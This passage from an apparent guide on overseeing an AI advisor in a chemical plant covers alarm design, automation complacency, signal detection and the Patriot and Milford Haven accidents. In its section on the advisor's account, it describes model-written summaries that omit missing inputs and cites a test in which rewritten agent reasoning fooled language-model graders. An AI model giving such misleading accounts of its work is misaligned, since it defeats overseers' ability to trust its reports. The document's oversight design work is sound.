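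Bayes' rule gives the size of the difference. Assume that fouling and warm coolant are the only explanations left, and that fouling has an 80% chance of being right. A high outlet temperature is equally likely under both, so it leaves the chance at 80%. If the coolant sensor reads high in 2% of fouling cases and 90% of warm-coolant cases, a high reading cuts the chance of fouling to

(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 8%.

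The designer can work out these rows from the input list before the plant installs the advisor, and keep them on the screen regardless of what the advisor ranks highly. Printing the expected value next to the actual one may help an operator who would otherwise look at the reading without noticing that it is abnormal, though none of the experiments tested this. An engineer should set the expected values independently of the advisor. If the advisor calculates them from a drifting sensor, the comparison could hide the error it is meant to expose. The table also needs revising whenever the plant finds a new cause of high outlet temperatures.

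### What a confidence figure adds

A confidence figure takes almost no space and can help operators decide which advice to check. In the table, the advisor gives 10,000 recommendations, 5% of them wrong, and marks each as high or low confidence. Checking a recommendation takes two minutes and catches 70% of errors.

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 9,000 | 1,000 |
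| Wrong | 180 (2%) | 320 (32%) |
| Checking time per error caught | 2 hours 23 minutes | 9 minutes |

An operator who checks only the low-confidence tenth of the recommendations reviews 64% of the wrong ones. These figures are invented. The benefit depends on the advisor's confidence being well calibrated, so that advice marked 90% is right nine times out of ten. The plant should test calibration separately for each type of recommendation, because an advisor can be well calibrated overall and still badly overconfident about some types, such as those about heat exchangers.

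The other 180 errors are more worrying because the operator has no warning. A drifted sensor can cause them. The advisor calculates its confidence from the same faulty reading as its diagnosis, so it may diagnose fouling in a clean exchanger with high confidence. High confidence is therefore a weak reason to skip a check when a mistake would be dangerous or hard to undo.

Experiments that displayed uncertainty have had mixed results. Bhaskara reports that trust in the study by Mercado and colleagues rose only when the display included uncertainty. In the experiment with the supply robot, adding uncertainty to the other three levels did not improve awareness further, and in a study by Stowers and colleagues it lowered usability ratings. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* also cites an experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which people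 classified targets more accurately when they could see the accuracy and uncertainty of the sensors, but took longer and had a higher workload. That experiment displayed uncertainty about the data, which is probably more useful to an operator than uncertainty about the conclusion. For example, "Coolant sensor last calibrated three years ago" gives the operator something specific to check, unlike "85%".

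### Displays that guide attention

An operator may be looking elsewhere even when the screen shows the right readings. Two studies published in 2026 used an eye tracker to draw attention to an event only if the person had missed it.

Jei and colleagues tested the idea with 25 students, most of them with military training or service. Each student commanded two simulated missions to protect a convoy, using three 70-inch displays and a touchscreen table. In one mission, if the student did not notice an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, the main display showed a message, a change of colour or a blinking box. The other mission had no such cues. Twice in each mission, the researchers called the student away to do another task.

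Students scored significantly better with the cues, on a measure that combined the convoy's condition, the time taken and the reporting of late air strikes. But only those who started without the cues clearly improved in their second mission. Those who started with the cues scored about the same both times. The researchers suggest that the cues help most once people know the task. A simpler explanation could be practice. If the cues add ten points and practice adds ten points to the second mission, students who start without cues improve by 20 points, while the others score the same both times. The results of this experiment are consistent with both explanations.

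The cues did not significantly speed up decisions after an interruption. The median time for complex decisions was 7 seconds with cues and 11 without, but for simple ones it was 5 seconds with cues and 4 without. Of the students, 88% said they had not noticed the cues. This suggests that the cues were not annoying, but makes it harder to say how they worked.

*Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (Jei, Armstrong and Sasangohar, 2026) then compared visual cues alone with visual cues plus a beep and a spoken message, using the same simulation and 35 participants. Adding sound raised the mission score by about nine points out of 100. That result was barely significant (*p* = 0.049) and came from a statistical procedure that tries many combinations of variables and keeps the best, which tends to exaggerate effects.

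In the sound condition, people noticed 64.3% of major events before the system gave a cue, compared with 45.8% in the visual-only condition. The researchers therefore suggest that the sounds kept people more alert in general. However, noticing more events did not lead to faster action. The system also gave a cue when someone noticed an event but didn't act promptly, and it gave cues about equally often in both conditions. The experiment had no condition without guidance, so it doesn't show how either kind of cue compares with an ordinary display.

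A control room could use an eye tracker more narrowly. If the operator moves to accept a diagnosis of fouling without having looked at the coolant inlet temperature, the screen could highlight that reading. This would be more specific than the permanent "Verify" message that failed in Skitka's experiment, and it wouldn't appear for operators who had already looked. None of these studies tested such cues on wrong advice. An eye tracker also records only where the eyes point, so it would count a reading as checked even if the operator looked at it without taking it in. And the screen can't highlight a reading it doesn't display, so someone would still have to choose which readings to show.

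### The advisor's account of its inputs

An advisor built on a language model can write its own summary of the data behind a recommendation. Because the model generates this summary, it may not match what the software actually fetched. By contrast, the surrounding software writes a log automatically, with an entry for each request the advisor makes and each reading that comes back. The table shows how the summary and the log might differ for the heat exchanger.

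| Log | Advisor's account |
|---|---|
| Outlet temperature, last hour: received | "The outlet temperature has risen by 4 degrees." |
| Coolant flow, last hour: received | "Coolant flow is normal." |
| Coolant inlet temperature: requested, no reply | No mention |

An operator who reads only the account will not learn that the advisor ruled out warm coolant without measuring the coolant's temperature, even though every sentence in the account is true.

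A persuasive account can also hide poor work from whoever reviews it. Richard and colleagues cite a test in which language models graded the work of AI agents. Rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the graders' false positive rate by up to 90%. This suggests that a plant should not rely on a second language model to check the first one's account, but because the graders were models, the result doesn't show how much operators would be misled.

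The account may also mix what the advisor measured with what it inferred. Richard and colleagues give the example of a naval system that maintains a picture of nearby ships from one watch to the next. It doesn't distinguish its earlier inferences from observations, so the officer who takes over can't tell how reliable the picture is. In the chemical plant, the advisor might fill the gap in the coolant data with an estimate based on yesterday's weather. If the screen shows "coolant inlet 21°C" with no label, the operator will probably take it for a measurement. Each value therefore needs a label showing how old it is and whether it was measured, estimated or typed in by staff.

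A log shows which readings reached the advisor, but it doesn't show whether they affected the recommendation or list data that the advisor never requested. In another of the naval examples, the system selects sources by checking for gaps in its own picture, so a gap it fails to detect produces no request and no log entry. The software can catch some of these gaps by comparing the log with the readings required for that type of recommendation. It should display any missing readings at the top of the screen, before the diagnosis.

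The account is still worth showing because the log contains no reasoning. The designer can link each statement in the account to the matching log entry, so the operator can open the readings behind "coolant flow is normal" with one click. A statement with no matching entry, such as "coolant temperature is normal" when no measurement arrived, should carry a visible warning that the advisor has no data for it.

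## Monitor the advisor through a shift

An operator can check one recommendation in minutes but works with the advisor for a shift of eight or twelve hours, and most of its advice is right. The operator has to decide what to look at, how often to look, and how much contrary evidence justifies questioning the advice. Even an operator who checks recommendations well can miss a fault that develops between checks or that the advisor never reports.

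### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory describes how people decide whether something is present when the evidence is unclear. For an operator who monitors an advisor, the "signal" is an error by the advisor.

| | Advisor is wrong | Advisor is right |
|---|---|---|
| Operator questions the advice | Hit | False alarm |
| Operator accepts the advice | Miss | Correct acceptance |

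Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how clearly the evidence separates wrong advice from right advice, in standard deviations. The threshold is how strong the evidence of an error must be before the operator questions the advice. An operator who lowers the threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. To catch more errors without more false alarms, the operator needs better evidence or needs to interpret it more accurately.

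The best threshold depends on how often the advisor is wrong. Suppose a share *p* of the advice is wrong and a miss costs *k* times as much as a false alarm. If the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread for right and wrong advice, the cheapest threshold, measured from the average for right advice, is

*d′*/2 + (1/*d′*) × ln[(1 − *p*)/(*kp*)].

The threshold rises as errors become rarer. The table shows the effect for *d′* = 2 and *k* = 5.

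| Share of advice that is wrong | Errors caught | Right advice questioned | Errors missed in 10,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87% | 19% | 266 of 2,000 |
| 5% | 63% | 5% | 185 of 500 |
| 1% | 31% | 0.6% | 69 of 100 |

The imaginary operator in this table never gets tired and knows exactly how often the advisor errs, but still misses more than two-thirds of the errors when they are rare. A high miss rate therefore does not prove complacency. As the advisor improves, the total number of misses falls, but the operator catches a smaller share of the errors that remain.

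If those errors are dangerous, the threshold should be lower. When an advisor is wrong 1% of the time and a missed error is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, an operator using the best threshold catches 84% of errors. But in every 10,000 recommendations, the operator also questions about 1,580 correct ones, and few control-room teams would tolerate that for long.

When operators can't see some of the advisor's inputs, they are less able to tell wrong advice from right, so their sensitivity (*d′*) falls. With 5% of the advice wrong and *k* = 5, halving *d′* from 2 to 1 cuts the share of errors they catch from 63% to 20%. Telling operators to be more suspicious lowers their threshold for suspecting an error but doesn't replace the missing evidence.

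### Hours of steady reliability

The calculation assumes that the operator is looking. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested whether people keep looking. Forty people used a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

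After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. They could evidently do the monitoring, but gave it less attention when they had other work. For some participants, the routine's reliability was constantly low, so the rarity of failures doesn't fully explain the result. People may also look less once the automation's behaviour becomes predictable.

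Later work supports the effect of competing tasks. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They detected fewer failures when their workload was high, and they overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Misses are harder to notice because, unlike false alarms, they leave the screen unchanged. An operator who checks only the advisor's recommendations will therefore overlook misses, which people are already worse at noticing than false alarms.

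That experiment did not repeat the comparison of constant and varying reliability. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites later reviews which conclude that complacency increases with workload and when reliability is constant. *Near-Perfect Automation* (Sibley, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) concludes that designers should reconsider the operator's role when automation almost never fails, and design for the individual operator.

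*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army report on air defence, cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour. Designers often respond by requiring operators to keep a log, but Hawley and colleagues point out that people can write down values without attending to what they mean.

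### From noticing a cue to acting on it

"The operator failed to monitor" can describe several different failures. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for human oversight that separates them. The framework grew out of a research seminar, and they have not tested it in an experiment. They treat monitoring as signal detection and list three conditions for it and two for intervening. The table applies these conditions to advice that a heat exchanger is fouling when the real problem is warm coolant.

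| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The cue is available | No screen shows the coolant inlet temperature. |
| The operator detects it | The reading is on a secondary screen that the operator last opened three hours ago. |
| The operator interprets it correctly | The operator sees that the coolant is warm but doesn't connect this with the diagnosis. |
| The operator is able to act | Only the shift manager may overrule the advisor, and the operator is reluctant to call. |
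| A useful action is feasible | The plant has already cut the feed and needs a day to restore it. |

Each failure needs its own remedy. The framework is most useful as a checklist for finding the weakest of the five conditions before an accident happens.

Gaube and colleagues also developed a template for documenting oversight and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. These exercises show that the template can reveal weaknesses on paper, but not that people who use it catch more errors.

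The framework also assigns monitoring to different groups of people. Operators watch individual outputs in real time, engineers watch combined results for gradual changes, and compliance staff check that the organisation meets its legal and contractual duties. The engineers' part is necessary because an operator can seldom tell from one shift that an advisor is getting worse. If *d* is the share of wrong advice that a check catches, the chance that *n* checks find at least one error is

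1 − (1 − *pd*)*ⁿ*.

Suppose the advisor's error rate rises from 1% to 5% and a check catches 70% of errors. An operator would then need about 65 checks for a 90% chance of finding at least one error, which takes 13 shifts at five checks per shift. Even then, finding one error would be weak evidence that the rate had risen, because an operator making 65 checks at the old rate would still have a 37% chance of finding at least one. Engineers who combine the results from every operator will see the change much sooner.

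### Monitoring alongside other work

Conklin and colleagues propose matching how much operators review to how busy they are. Their example is a submarine technician who handles weapons and sonar data and also watches a security display for a network of nearly a thousand nodes. An AI system investigates anomalies and produces step-by-step reasoning faster than the technician, who is supposed to review it, or anyone else could read it.

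The proposed software would estimate the technician's load from the state of the submarine. More than 15 tracked contacts, or three manoeuvres in an hour, would count as high load. It would estimate the risk of an intrusion separately, because the two can move in opposite directions. A routine communications period, for example, is quiet for the crew but opens the network to attack. Depending on load and risk, the software would then log each case without review, ask the technician to check the riskiest step, ask for a check of the whole chain of reasoning, or send the case to experts ashore.

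This is a design, not an experiment. Its central claim, which Conklin and colleagues call a hypothesis, is that conditions on board predict how well people review. They acknowledge that hiding more cases from a busy technician could encourage rubber-stamping. To counter this, the software would keep every hidden case for a later audit and regularly force a human review. A chemical plant could easily borrow the idea, since control room staff already know that a start-up is busier than a quiet night. But the plant shouldn't simply drop the checks at busy times, because an advisor may also be less reliable during a start-up.

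In an experiment reported in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), eighteen people supervised a simulated autonomous car and a simulated drone, one at a time, so the results don't show what happens when someone supervises several vehicles at once. In each trial, up to three other vehicles approached. The participants watched camera views, wore a vest that vibrated to show each vehicle's direction, or did both. They then rated their own awareness and workload.

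| Average self-rated awareness | Car | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 21.3 | 16.0 |
| Vest only, screens off | 23.7 | 21.5 |

Supervising the drone was harder, probably because threats could come from 14 positions at three heights, compared with 8 positions around the car. The vest raised awareness ratings without adding to the workload. People also felt more aware with the screens off, which is the more interesting result for control rooms. The vest gave them a finished answer ("behind you, to the left") instead of pictures, much as an advisor gives a diagnosis instead of readings. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which scores on this questionnaire were more closely linked to people's confidence than scores on a knowledge test were. Operators who feel well informed by an advisor may therefore know less about the plant than they think. The trials were also short and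 each included a hazard, so they don't show how awareness changes over uneventful hours.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US crews using the Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot's software tracks objects by radar and classifies them. It can then leave the decision to fire to the crew, or fire by itself unless the crew stops it.

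The first aircraft lost was a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the sequence. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, not only those Iraq was likely to have. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed a missile heading straight for them. The Tornado did not answer an electronic identification query, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically, because its equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The Patriot crew fired and killed both people on board.

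The software had already counted the missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so the missing reply was not independent evidence for the classification. The same fault contributed to the wrong classification and then seemed to confirm it. A wider picture of the air traffic could have contradicted the classification, but the crew had none because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring unit's radio. The inquiry judged that a better picture would have made them more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly.

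Ten days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Nathan White, as The Register (2004) reports. This time the software had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

These errors were extremely rare compared with the number of friendly flights, but not compared with the number of times Patriot crews fired. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US Department of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine enemy missiles that Patriot had to engage. The two shootdowns amount to one in 20,500 flights, but US crews fired at only 11 targets, so 18% of their engagements were against friendly aircraft. Signal detection theory implies that crews should have readily questioned a "missile" on the screen, but their training had taught them to do the opposite.

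*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces that training back over many years. Tests before the war had shown that the software sometimes misclassified targets, but this finding did not reach the crews' training. Crews practised routine drills in a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

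In some of the incidents, a person had to approve the launch. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that Patriot was working semi-automatically and that an operator confirmed the wrong identification. The crew's formal authority made little difference when they had been taught to agree with the system. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also had very little time to decide, about a minute according to the British inquiry and less than ten seconds according to Hawley. If each reading takes five seconds, the crew had time for about twelve readings by the inquiry's estimate and only one by Hawley's.

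The nine successful engagements could not have revealed the poor supervision, because a crew that approves everything gets the right result whenever the software is right. The earlier signs were in the test reports and the training, but nobody acted on them. Hawley describes similar problems, including more simulated friendly fire, in a test of updated Patriot software that was supposed to correct them.

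Inattention doesn't explain all of this. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed the rules of engagement, although a US general spoke of the operators' "lack of vigilance". The inquiry listed eight contributing factors, including the software's criteria, the rules themselves and the missing communications. Its evidence fits a lack of independent data and too much trust better than it fits a crew that had stopped watching.

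The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. That would probably help, but Kahn and colleagues describe a case in which a crew with more control made the opposite mistake. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were under great stress and also fighting Iranian ships, and Navy training had encouraged people to rely on their own judgement. Crews need enough independent evidence, and enough time, to tell whether the system is right or wrong.

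### A monitoring plan

A monitoring plan starts with the time available. In the invented plant, looking at each of the 40 displayed values for five seconds takes 200 seconds. A round of all 600 measurements would take 50 minutes, even if every one were on a screen. Suppose the operator can spend ten minutes of each hour on monitoring. The time could go to the following:

| Task | Time per hour |
|---|---|
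| Ten critical readings, every 15 minutes | 200 seconds |
| The other 30 displayed readings, once | 150 seconds |
| Twenty readings from secondary screens, chosen at random | 100 seconds |
| One diagnosis without the advisor | 150 seconds |
| **Total** | **600 seconds** |

The operator should do these rounds even when the advisor reports nothing, since people are especially likely to overlook a fault the automation has missed. The critical readings are those that would expose the most dangerous errors. If the secondary screens hold 240 readings and the software doesn't repeat its choices, the operator sees all of them in a 12-hour shift. The other 320 measurements aren't on any screen, so the operator can't sample them.

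How often an operator needs to look at a reading depends on how long it appears abnormal before damage occurs. If this warning period lasts *w* minutes and the operator looks every *t* minutes, the chance that a look falls within it is *w*/*t*, up to 100%. An hourly look would catch a 20-minute warning only a third of the time. A look every 15 minutes would always catch it, but might leave only five minutes to act. Software should monitor for warnings that last less than a few minutes.

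In the unaided diagnosis, the operator assesses the state of one part of the plant while the screen hides the advisor's assessment, then compares the two. Urgent recommendations should still appear at once. The exercise gives the operator practice, and any disagreement is useful to the engineers. The evidence for the exercise is indirect. Hawley and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy in which shifting a task between person and machine gave better performance than a fixed division. The 1993 experiment also suggests that a break in the routine helps, though it varied the quality of the automation and never removed it.

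Operators can also take turns monitoring. The vigilance studies suggest changing over about every half hour on a quiet display, although they measured how attention declines, not whether rotation restores it. The new person needs to know what the plant has been doing, so it is better to rotate between people already in the control room than to bring in someone from outside.

A second person helps most when they have different data from the operator. If two people each catch 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84%. If they look at the same screen and are misled in the same way, together they still catch only about 60%. The extra person in Skitka's experiment looked at the same display and made no significant difference. In the plant, the second person could be a field operator who reads a gauge at the exchanger before hearing the diagnosis. The plan should specify who makes the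 final decision, so that neither leaves it to the other.

Software has to monitor the measurements that nobody has time to sample. It can report inputs that have stopped arriving, values that have not changed for suspiciously long, and pairs of sensors whose readings have begun to diverge. It should run separately from the advisor, because a fault in the advisor's software could disable the monitoring too. Slow drift is harder to detect when all the related sensors drift together, so the sensors still need regular calibration.

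These checks can also fail silently. The Tornado's crew had a cockpit warning for a failed identification system, but some power failures did not trigger it. After the inquiry, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended a warning that covers every type of failure, and a live test with a ground or air controller after each take-off. A plant can run a similar test at the start of each shift by running a recorded fault through a copy of the advisor and disconnecting one of the copy's inputs, to see whether the operator's screen shows that the reading is missing.

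## Design the alarms

An operator who checks the critical readings every 15 minutes can still miss a fault that does damage within five. Alarms draw attention to such faults by interrupting whatever the operator is doing. An advisor that reads 600 measurements can raise alarms about faults that nobody would spot among 40 displayed values. It can also raise more alarms than anyone can answer, and the operator may not see the data needed to tell real alarms from false ones.

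### What an alarm is for

An alarm alerts the operator to a problem that needs action. Three documents guide alarm design in process plants. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the fourth edition of a British industry guide known as EEMUA 191. *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), from the International Society of Automation (ISA), is the current American standard, ISA-18.2, which ISA has begun revising. The international standard, IEC 62682, was developed from the American one. Its second edition, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), made only minor technical changes.

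Alarms differ from other messages because they require action, and EEMUA's guide deals separately with alerts, events and prompts. In the invented chemical plant, "coolant pump stopped" is an alarm because the operator has minutes to respond. "Exchanger fouling, clean within two weeks" is useful advice that belongs in a list the operator reads at a quiet moment. If the advisor announces both with the same sound, the operator learns that responding to it can usually wait.

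A designer can test a proposed alarm by writing down what the operator should do when it sounds and how long they have to do it. If the operator has nothing to do, the message should not be an alarm. For an advisor's alarms, the designer should also write down which reading would confirm the problem and whether the operator can see that reading.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

*Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, collects the targets in the three documents and adds its own limits for poor performance. All the figures are for one operator's console.

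| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 (ISA and IEC) | More than 20 |
| Share of time in a flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Alarms active for a day or so | Under 5 (ISA and IEC) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |

In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. By the usual definition, a flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five do. The table relies on the 2013 edition of the EEMUA guide, so a designer should check it against the 2024 edition.

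The target of one alarm per ten minutes, or 72 in a 12-hour shift, is based on the assumption that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process respond. The target is a rule of thumb for large plants with a central control room, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises other plants to adjust it.

The average alarm rate can also hide a flood. A plant with 30 alarms in ten minutes and none for the next five hours meets the target, although the operator probably missed several of the 30. The peak rate and the share of time in a flood matter more than the average because operators need alarms most during an upset, which is also when most alarm systems fail.

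Alarms are a much worse problem in other fields. Conklin and colleagues cite up to 350 alarms per bed per day in intensive care, or about 2.4 every ten minutes. In hospitals, between 85% and 99.4% of alarms are invalid. Teams that defend computer networks receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and cannot act on two-thirds of them.

### The Milford Haven explosion

The standard example of an alarm flood is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. The Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, summarises its investigation in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. An electrical storm disturbed the plant in the morning. Over the next few hours, liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve had shut, while the control system showed the valve as open. When the vessel filled, the liquid escaped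 through the pressure relief system into the pipework leading to the flare, where refineries burn off waste gas. The pipework could not handle liquid and broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

*Better Alarm Handling*, the regulator's information sheet for industry, reports that the two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes. That is one every 2.4 seconds, or about 25 times the rate that now counts as a flood for one operator. If the two had split the alarms and spent five seconds on each, reading them would have taken the whole 11 minutes and left no time to act.

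The investigators concluded that the number of alarms made the operators respond less effectively. They also found that the control panel gave no overview of the process, that the refinery had modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms alone might not have prevented the explosion.

An advisor could have reduced the 275 alarms to a few probable causes. But if it had relied on the valve signal, it could have grouped the alarms under the wrong cause, and operators would have found its short list more convincing than the 275 separate alarms. To find the error, a person or a system had to compare the valve signal with other evidence, such as the flow out of the vessel.

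### Why most alarms about a rare fault are false

An operator can also face too many false alarms without an alarm flood. Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 periods, and the advisor catches 95% of faults but raises a false alarm in 2% of normal periods. The table shows the results over a million periods at that false-alarm rate and at 0.1%.

| | False alarms in 2% of normal periods | False alarms in 0.1% of normal periods |
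|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 950 | 950 |
| False alarms | 19,980 | 999 |
| Missed faults | 50 | 50 |
| **Share of alarms that are real** | **4.5%** | **49%** |

The share of alarms that signal a real problem is the positive predictive value. If *p* is the share of periods with a fault, *d* the share of faults the advisor catches and *f* the share of normal periods with a false alarm, it equals

*pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

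The advisor in the first column raises 21 false alarms for each real one, although it looks good on paper, because normal periods outnumber faulty ones by 999 to 1. Catching more faults would barely help, since only 4.8% of its alarms would be real even if it caught every fault.

Reducing false alarms helps much more, but if the designer does it only by requiring stronger evidence before an alarm sounds, the advisor will miss more faults. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, raising the threshold until false alarms fall from 2% to 0.1% would also cut the share of faults caught from 95% to 73%, so missed faults would rise from 50 to about 270. To match the results in the second column, the advisor needs better evidence, such as readings from an extra sensor.

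Such an advisor could easily meet the targets for alarm rates. If each period lasts ten minutes, the first column means about three false alarms a day and one real alarm a week, far below the target rate of 144 alarms a day. So a plant needs to track the share of real alarms separately. The rates also add up across faults. If the advisor watches for 50 kinds of fault and each produces false alarms in 2% of periods, false alarms alone use up the whole allowance of one alarm per ten minutes.

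### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

Operators depend on an alarm system by acting when an alarm sounds (compliance) and leaving the readings alone when it is silent (reliance). False alarms should mainly make operators slower to act, while missed faults should mainly make them less willing to trust silence.

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tested this with 39 student pilots who each flew a simulated drone. The pilots navigated, searched the ground for camouflaged targets and watched gauges for ten system failures. One group had no alarms, another had perfect alarms, and the other two had alarms that were 60% reliable. In one of these two groups, the alarms produced three false alarms and one miss, and in the other they produced one false alarm and three misses. An eye tracker recorded where the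 pilots looked.

| | No alarms | Perfect | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time until first look at the gauges, high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Share of looking time on the gauges, low workload | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |

Pilots whose alarms tended to miss failures still looked at the gauges within about four seconds of an alarm, but in quiet periods they spent more time on the gauges than pilots with no alarms. Pilots who had more false alarms took 16 seconds to look, then spent several more seconds examining the gauges before they responded. The two kinds of error therefore had largely different effects, although false alarms also led pilots to watch the gauges about twice as much as perfect alarms did.

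Under high workload, both unreliable systems were worse than having no system. Under low workload, every group detected every failure, and all the alarms made responses faster. Each group had only about ten pilots, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a fall from 92% to 42% is hard to dismiss.

Wickens and Dixon (2007) compared results from many experiments and concluded that an aid less than about 70% reliable may be worse than none. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, put the threshold at about 75%. They add that people may keep depending on a less reliable aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

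A designer should look at how often an alarm is real and how often silence means that there is no fault, and should not compare an advisor's overall accuracy with these thresholds. Faults were common in the drone experiment but are rare in a plant. The advisor that raises false alarms 2% of the time is right in 98% of periods, yet 95% of its alarms are false. A broken advisor that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.9% of periods.

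People respond to these two figures. In the doctoral thesis *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) meta-analysed earlier experiments. People more often acted on alarms without checking when a larger share of them was real, and more often accepted silence without checking when it was more trustworthy. They checked more when either figure was worse. Checking seemed to depend more on missed faults than on false alarms, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08).

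In Schuler's experiments, people learned from feedback after each decision and adjusted their responses to alarms and to silence separately. Plant operators often get no such feedback. If they cut the feed after an alarm and nothing happens, they may never learn whether they prevented an accident or responded to a false alarm.

The larger data gap should make both problems worse, although none of these experiments tested this. The drone pilots could check the gauges when they doubted an alarm, but an operator who cannot see the inputs behind an alarm can only obey or ignore it. With 21 false alarms for every real one, ignoring it will soon seem sensible. The absence of an alarm is even harder to check, because nothing indicates where to look.

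### Experience of missed alarms

Bahner and colleagues tested whether experiencing missed alarms makes people less willing to assume that nothing is wrong when no alarm sounds. In their version of the space-capsule simulation, 23 students first practised with an aid that announced and diagnosed faults. The researchers told everyone that the aid could fail. During training, the aid announced all ten faults for one group but missed two for the other, and the experimenter pointed out the misses afterwards.

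The students then worked through 14 faults in 100 minutes. The aid gave no alarm for the 10th or 13th fault and misdiagnosed the 14th. An unannounced fault counted as missed if a reading went far outside its normal range before the student raised the alarm by hand.

| | Only told about failures | Had experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute with no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
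| Failed to detect the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to detect the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |

Warning students that the aid could fail was a poor substitute for letting them see it fail. By the second unannounced fault, the students who had only been warned did nearly as well as the others, probably because they had by then seen the aid miss a fault. In a plant, the first missed fault could destroy a reactor vessel, which is another reason to rehearse failures in a simulator.

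The experience improved checks of the readings when the aid was silent, but not checks of its diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis. The earlier Berlin training with wrong diagnoses improved students' checks of diagnoses, but they did not look at the readings more often when the aid was silent. People seem to judge an aid's alarms and its diagnoses separately, so training needs to include failures of both.

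Each group had only about a dozen students, and the session was too short to show how long the effect lasts. The students who detected the first unannounced fault had not checked significantly more than those who missed it, so more frequent checking may not fully explain the improvement. An operator who distrusts the advisor's silence also can't check the relevant readings, as these students could, if no screen displays them.

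### Show how likely an alarm is to be real

A designer can use different signals for likely and doubtful alarms. Suppose the advisor does not read a certain instrument, and that instrument agrees with 90% of the advisor's real alarms and 5% of its false ones. An alarm sounds only if the instrument agrees. Otherwise, it appears silently in a list. The table shows the results for the advisor that raises false alarms in 2% of normal periods.

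| | Instrument agrees: alarm sounds | Instrument disagrees: list only |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 855 | 95 |
| False | 999 | 18,981 |
| **Share that are real** | **46%** | **0.5%** |

The operator hears 1,854 alarms instead of 20,930, and nearly half of the alarms they hear are real, but 95 real faults appear only in the list. That may be acceptable for a fouling exchanger but not for a fault that could burst a vessel. For a fault that dangerous, both kinds of alarm should sound.

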